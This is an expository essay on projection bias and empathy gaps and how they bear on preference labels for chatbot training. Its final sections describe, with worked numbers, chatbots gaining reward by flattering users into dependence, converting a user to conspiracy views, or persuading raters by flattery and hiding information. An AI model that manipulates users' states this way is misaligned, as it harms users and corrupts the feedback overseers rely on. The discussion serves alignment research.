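### How people misjudge what they will want

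Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The choice was between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. The researchers approached some people straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and told them at which of those two times the snack would arrive. Each combination had 50 people. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack:

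| | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 44% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

(The text of the paper implies 42% for the top right cell, but its counts give 44%.)

People allowed for their future hunger, but not enough. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap. A "hot" state is one of strong need or feeling, such as hunger, pain or fear, and a "cold" state is a state without such a need or feeling. People in either state find it hard to imagine what they will want in the other.

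Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this into a formula. Someone in state s′ who predicts the utility of c in a future state s arrives at:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

If α is 0, the prediction is correct, and if α is 1, the person expects their tastes to stay the same. In the earlier example, bread was worth 3 to a hungry person and 0 to a fed one, and a novel was worth 1 to both. With α at 0.4, a hungry person choosing something for after dinner expects the bread to be worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and wrongly chooses the bread over the novel.

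We can roughly estimate α from the snack choices if we assume, as Loewenstein and colleagues do, that people whose state would be the same in a week chose what they truly wanted. When the choices are converted into score gaps, people who were hungry both times favoured the unhealthy snacks by 1.27, and people who were full both times favoured fruit by 1.05. Full people who expected to be hungry favoured the unhealthy snacks by only 0.24, which implies an α of 0.44. Hungry people who expected to be full favoured fruit by 0.24, which implies an α of 0.35. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, so having eaten gave people no clear advantage in predicting their own tastes.

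A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the 101 others switched to fruit. Many of those who switched were in the same state as when they first chose, so Read and van Leeuwen doubt that these people had mispredicted their tastes. They compare the switchers to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, wanting their future selves to show restraint that they don't want to show now. A person's two choices can therefore conflict even when the person is equally hungry both times.

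Later evidence from real purchases also fits the formula. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. This suggests that people who ordered on a cold day overestimated how much they would want the item later. The effect is small for such a large drop in temperature, but return rates leave out customers who regretted the purchase and kept it.

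### Whose choice has authority

Many people would trust the preferences a person has when calm and rested. The same idea underlies the advice to sleep on a decision and laws that give consumers a few days to cancel certain purchases. A developer who sets "calm" as the reference state for every reply also relies on it.

But calm people can be poor judges of pain, fear and illness. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. In another study, people who were not on dialysis rated life with it at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

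Patients and healthy people might use such a scale differently, although one team found that a more precise scale widened the gap between their ratings. Other researchers avoided comparing separate groups by following people waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, while those still without one reported a higher quality of life than they had predicted. Both groups had underestimated how much they would get used to their situation.

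The chemotherapy answers are harder to interpret because the two percentages fit two explanations. Loewenstein and colleagues think a day of life becomes more valuable when death is close, and that healthy people fail to appreciate this. Someone who trusts the judgments people make when calm could reply that fear makes patients accept treatment that isn't worth the suffering.

Read and van Leeuwen write that when a decision has delayed consequences, the relevant preferences are those the person will have when the consequences occur. This rule favours the hungry person's taste for a snack that they will eat when hungry, and the patient's view of chemotherapy. The rule is less helpful when the person experiences the consequences in several states. For example, a bereaved user who reads a reply in tears at midnight may act on it the following week with a clearer head.

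Economists have also developed a way to rank some options without choosing between selves. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice by the available options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but not which option is better for them. Examples include which option is labelled the default, or an arbitrary number that someone has just seen. The paper ranks option x above option y only if people never choose y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If choices conflict, the two options stay unranked.

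If we treat the rater's state as an ancillary condition, we can apply this rule to the earlier example with three replies. Calm raters ranked the practical reply first and distressed raters ranked it last, but both put the consoling reply above the referral, so the rule ranks that pair and rules out the referral. It leaves the practical and consoling replies unranked. (Real raters waver, so a developer would have to replace "never" with something like "in a minority of labels in every state".)

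Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking contains no cycles, and that no other rule that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs. However, adding conditions can only remove rankings. A developer who recorded ten states instead of two might find hardly any pairs of replies that raters ranked the same way in all ten.

They therefore allow analysts to exclude some choices, mainly those in which people misunderstood their options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, which isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, a developer could discard a tired rater's label if the rater never read the second reply, but keep it if the rater read both carefully.

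Bernheim and Rangel object to letting people decide for themselves which of their states should count, because that decision is just another choice, made at a particular time and in particular circumstances. Giving it special authority would require a further choice to justify it, and so on without end. The proposed experiment did something similar when it asked raters whether they stood by a choice once reminded that they were tired. The reminder could still reveal that a rater had misread a reply, but it can't prove that the reminded self has more authority than the tired one.

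### The rater's state and the user's state

Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what determines how good an option is, as in state-dependent utility, rather than as an ancillary condition. They also offer a test that counts against giving weight to a hungry rater's labels, although their view of hunger may seem to support doing so.

The test is to imagine someone else making the decision. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the colours stay the same whoever chooses, so the planner can sensibly ask which the person would pick. A condition that belongs to the act of choosing, such as the moment the person decides, changes if someone else chooses.

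When a user asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe, replacing the rater changes whose hunger might influence the rating, but not how hungry the user is. By this test, the user's state can affect which reply is better, because the user will experience the result, while the rater's state cannot unless the rater is also the user.

Having calm raters do all the labelling would still leave an empathy gap between the rater and the user whenever a calm rater judges a reply to a distressed user. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs in which owners asked for $6.37 on average and people without a mug offered $1.85. When the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses about the other group's price, owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both groups' guesses moved a little over half of the way from their own price to the other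 group's actual price, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45.

Suppose raters make the same kind of error, with α at 0.4. In the two-weight example, a calm person preferred the accurate reply by 0.8 and a distressed person preferred the warm one by 0.4. If a calm rater judges for a distressed user, the rater's estimate of the user's score gap is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.08 in favour of the accurate reply. The chance of choosing the accurate reply in each combination is then:

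| | Calm user | Distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm rater | 69% | 52% |
| Distressed rater | 58% | 40% |

The labels are correct only when the rater and the user are in the same state. The calm rater's label reverses the distressed user's preference by a small margin. If the developer recorded only the rater's state and then set it to calm, the reward model would reproduce this error. If the developer recorded both states, they could estimate α from the four combinations and set the rater's state equal to the user's.

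This again assumes that distress is the same in both people, but a rater who is upset by descriptions of abuse may be no better than a calm colleague at imagining grief. Loewenstein and colleagues also note that the size of the bias may vary between states.

It may be more practical to ask calm raters to consider what the user is going through. In one of the medical studies, non-patients gave estimates closer to patients' own ratings after researchers had them think carefully about how people adapt. Instructions to raters might have a similar effect on preference labels, though those results concern chronic illness.

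Bernheim and Rangel discuss a related case, a person whose anxiety attacks are both unpleasant and mentally paralysing. The person may be unable to choose well during an attack, but Bernheim and Rangel think it would be a mistake to substitute the choices of someone who feels fine. They would instead predict what the person would choose if equally anxious but able to think clearly. For the grief pair, this means asking a clear-headed rater what would help someone who feels as the user does, rather than what the rater would like to receive on a good day.

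### A distressed user who prefers flattery

Giving weight to the user's state seems reasonable when the user wants comfort, but it could also justify telling upset people whatever they want to hear. For example, the bereaved user might write an angry letter blaming a brother for their mother's death and ask the chatbot whether it is any good. While still in tears, the user might prefer a reply that calls the letter brave and beautifully written to a sympathetic one that says one of the accusations is cruel and suggests waiting a day before sending it.

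The user's distress is a good reason to make the honest reply gentler, because it changes how criticism feels to read. But the distress doesn't make the letter less cruel or the brother more forgiving. A reply's value therefore depends partly on how the user feels tonight and partly on facts that those feelings don't change.

It also matters why the user prefers the flattering reply. If the user believes the praise, they mistake it for a sincere verdict that the letter is good. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule for excluding choices, a developer could disregard this preference because the user misunderstands the options. But if the user knows the praise is empty and wants to hear it anyway, there is no misunderstanding, so the developer can't exclude the choice on the same ground.

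The user could still be wrong about next week. Suppose the flattering reply is worth 3 to the user tonight and −2 next week, when they are calm and the brother has stopped answering the phone. The honest reply is worth 1 on each occasion. With α at 0.4, the user predicts:

| Reply | Tonight | Next week, as predicted | Predicted total | Next week, in fact | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
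| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The user chooses flattery because tonight's pleasure distorts their forecast of its later effects. A developer could favour the honest reply here without holding that calm selves have more authority than distressed ones, because both totals count the distressed user's feelings tonight in full. But this argument works only because the reply has later effects that the user misjudges. If the user had asked about a poem for a diary that nobody else would read, empty praise might do no harm next week, and the case against it would have to rest on the value of honesty.

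### When the chatbot can change the user's state

A chatbot can change a user's state as well as respond to it. A developer who rewards the chatbot for pleasing users in whatever state they are currently in may give it an incentive to change that state. Shops have the same incentive, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that sellers use hype, enticing displays and mood-inducing music because buyers mistake a passing enthusiasm for a lasting one.

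In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a model in which the user's reward function can change during an interaction. The function depends on the user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can affect that state. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user called Bob. Bob hates it at first, so the first showing scores −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later showing at 100 points. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets a higher total by converting him if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

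The same structure can arise with flattery. Suppose a user is either independent or dependent on praise, and scores each kind of reply as follows:

| | Independent user | Dependent user |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering reply | −2 | 3 |
| No reply | 0 | 0 |

A flattering reply makes the user dependent by the next turn, and a candid reply or silence makes the user independent. If the user starts out independent, T candid replies earn T points in total. With T flattering replies, the first costs 2 points and each later one earns 3:

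| Turns | Always candid | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 |

From three turns onwards, the chatbot gets more reward by making the user dependent, although the independent user would have objected. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for systems that can permanently switch a user from one reward function to another. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

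They compare eight objectives that a developer could give such a system. Applied to the flattery example over ten turns, they lead to these chatbots:

| Objective | Whose scores count | User starts independent | User starts dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each turn | Flatters | Flatters |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Flatters | Flatters |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Candid | Flatters |
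| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have been without the chatbot | Candid | Flatters once, then candid |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each turn, but the chatbot may not alter how the user's state develops | Candid | Candid |
| Myopic reward | The user now, ignoring later turns | Candid | Flatters |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer picks (here the independent one) | Candid | Candid |
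| ParetoUD | Every possible self, none of whom may be worse off than without the chatbot | At most three flattering replies | At most three flattering replies |

Final reward is the most permissive. It does not count the objections of the user's earlier selves, so it rewards even a single flattering reply, because the reply makes the user dependent and the dependent user then scores it at 3. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge a reply after reading it. Training may then reward a chatbot for persuading the rater by any available means, including flattery, an air of authority and hiding information.

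Optimizing the initial reward, which reflects the preferences a user starts with, protects a user who is independent at the start, but it also keeps an already dependent user from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer learned a client's preferences while the client still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the reward model later may not help, because by then the client may repeat the old preferences.

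The two objectives that produce candid replies in both columns also have drawbacks. Under constrained real-time reward, a chatbot may not change the user's state even for the better, which rules out much of what a therapist or teacher does. Privileged reward is the same idea as fixing a reference state, and the developer has to defend the choice of state. It can also lead to influence that makes the user miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his present self would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

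The last objective, ParetoUD, works like the rule of ranking replies only when all states agree. It allows up to three flattering replies in ten because the independent user gains 7 points from seven candid replies and loses 6 from three flattering ones, which is still 1 point better than having no chatbot. A fourth flattering reply would leave that user 2 points worse off than having no chatbot. This example is favourable to the objective because both selves like candour. In the conspiracy example, the two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the only policy that satisfies the objective is to do nothing.

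Planning only one turn ahead removes some of these incentives, and ordinary chatbot training comes close to this because it scores one reply at a time. But such short planning can also hide long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains attention now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further may learn to avoid it.

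If a reward model takes the user's state as an input, it matters when the developer measures that state. If the developer measures it before the reply, a chatbot trained on single replies gains nothing by changing how the user feels. If the developer measures it afterwards, or trains the chatbot on whole conversations, the chatbot can raise its score by moving the user into a state in which they are easier to please. Recording the state does not by itself solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues note that someone would still have to decide which reward function to use to evaluate the outcome, even if the system had full knowledge of the user's cognitive state.

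The developer also cannot forbid all influence, because consoling someone is an attempt to change how they feel. The numbers in the flattery example could equally describe a frightened patient who dislikes the first session of a treatment and is glad of every later one. In that case, the chatbot that persists despite the initial objection is the good one. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the influence in their own example can seem desirable if the story is changed and the mathematics is kept the same. Whether a change in the user is legitimate depends on facts that are not in the scores, such as whether the chatbot deceived the user.

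Consumer law suggests a partial safeguard. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that if buyers can return a product once they have calmed down, and returns are costly to the seller, the seller has a reason to put buyers in an ordinary mood instead of an excited one. A developer could copy this by asking users to rate a reply several days after they received it. This should work for passing moods, which will usually have faded by then. It would not work for a user whom the chatbot had flattered every day in between, because that user would still be dependent on the chatbot when asked for the rating.
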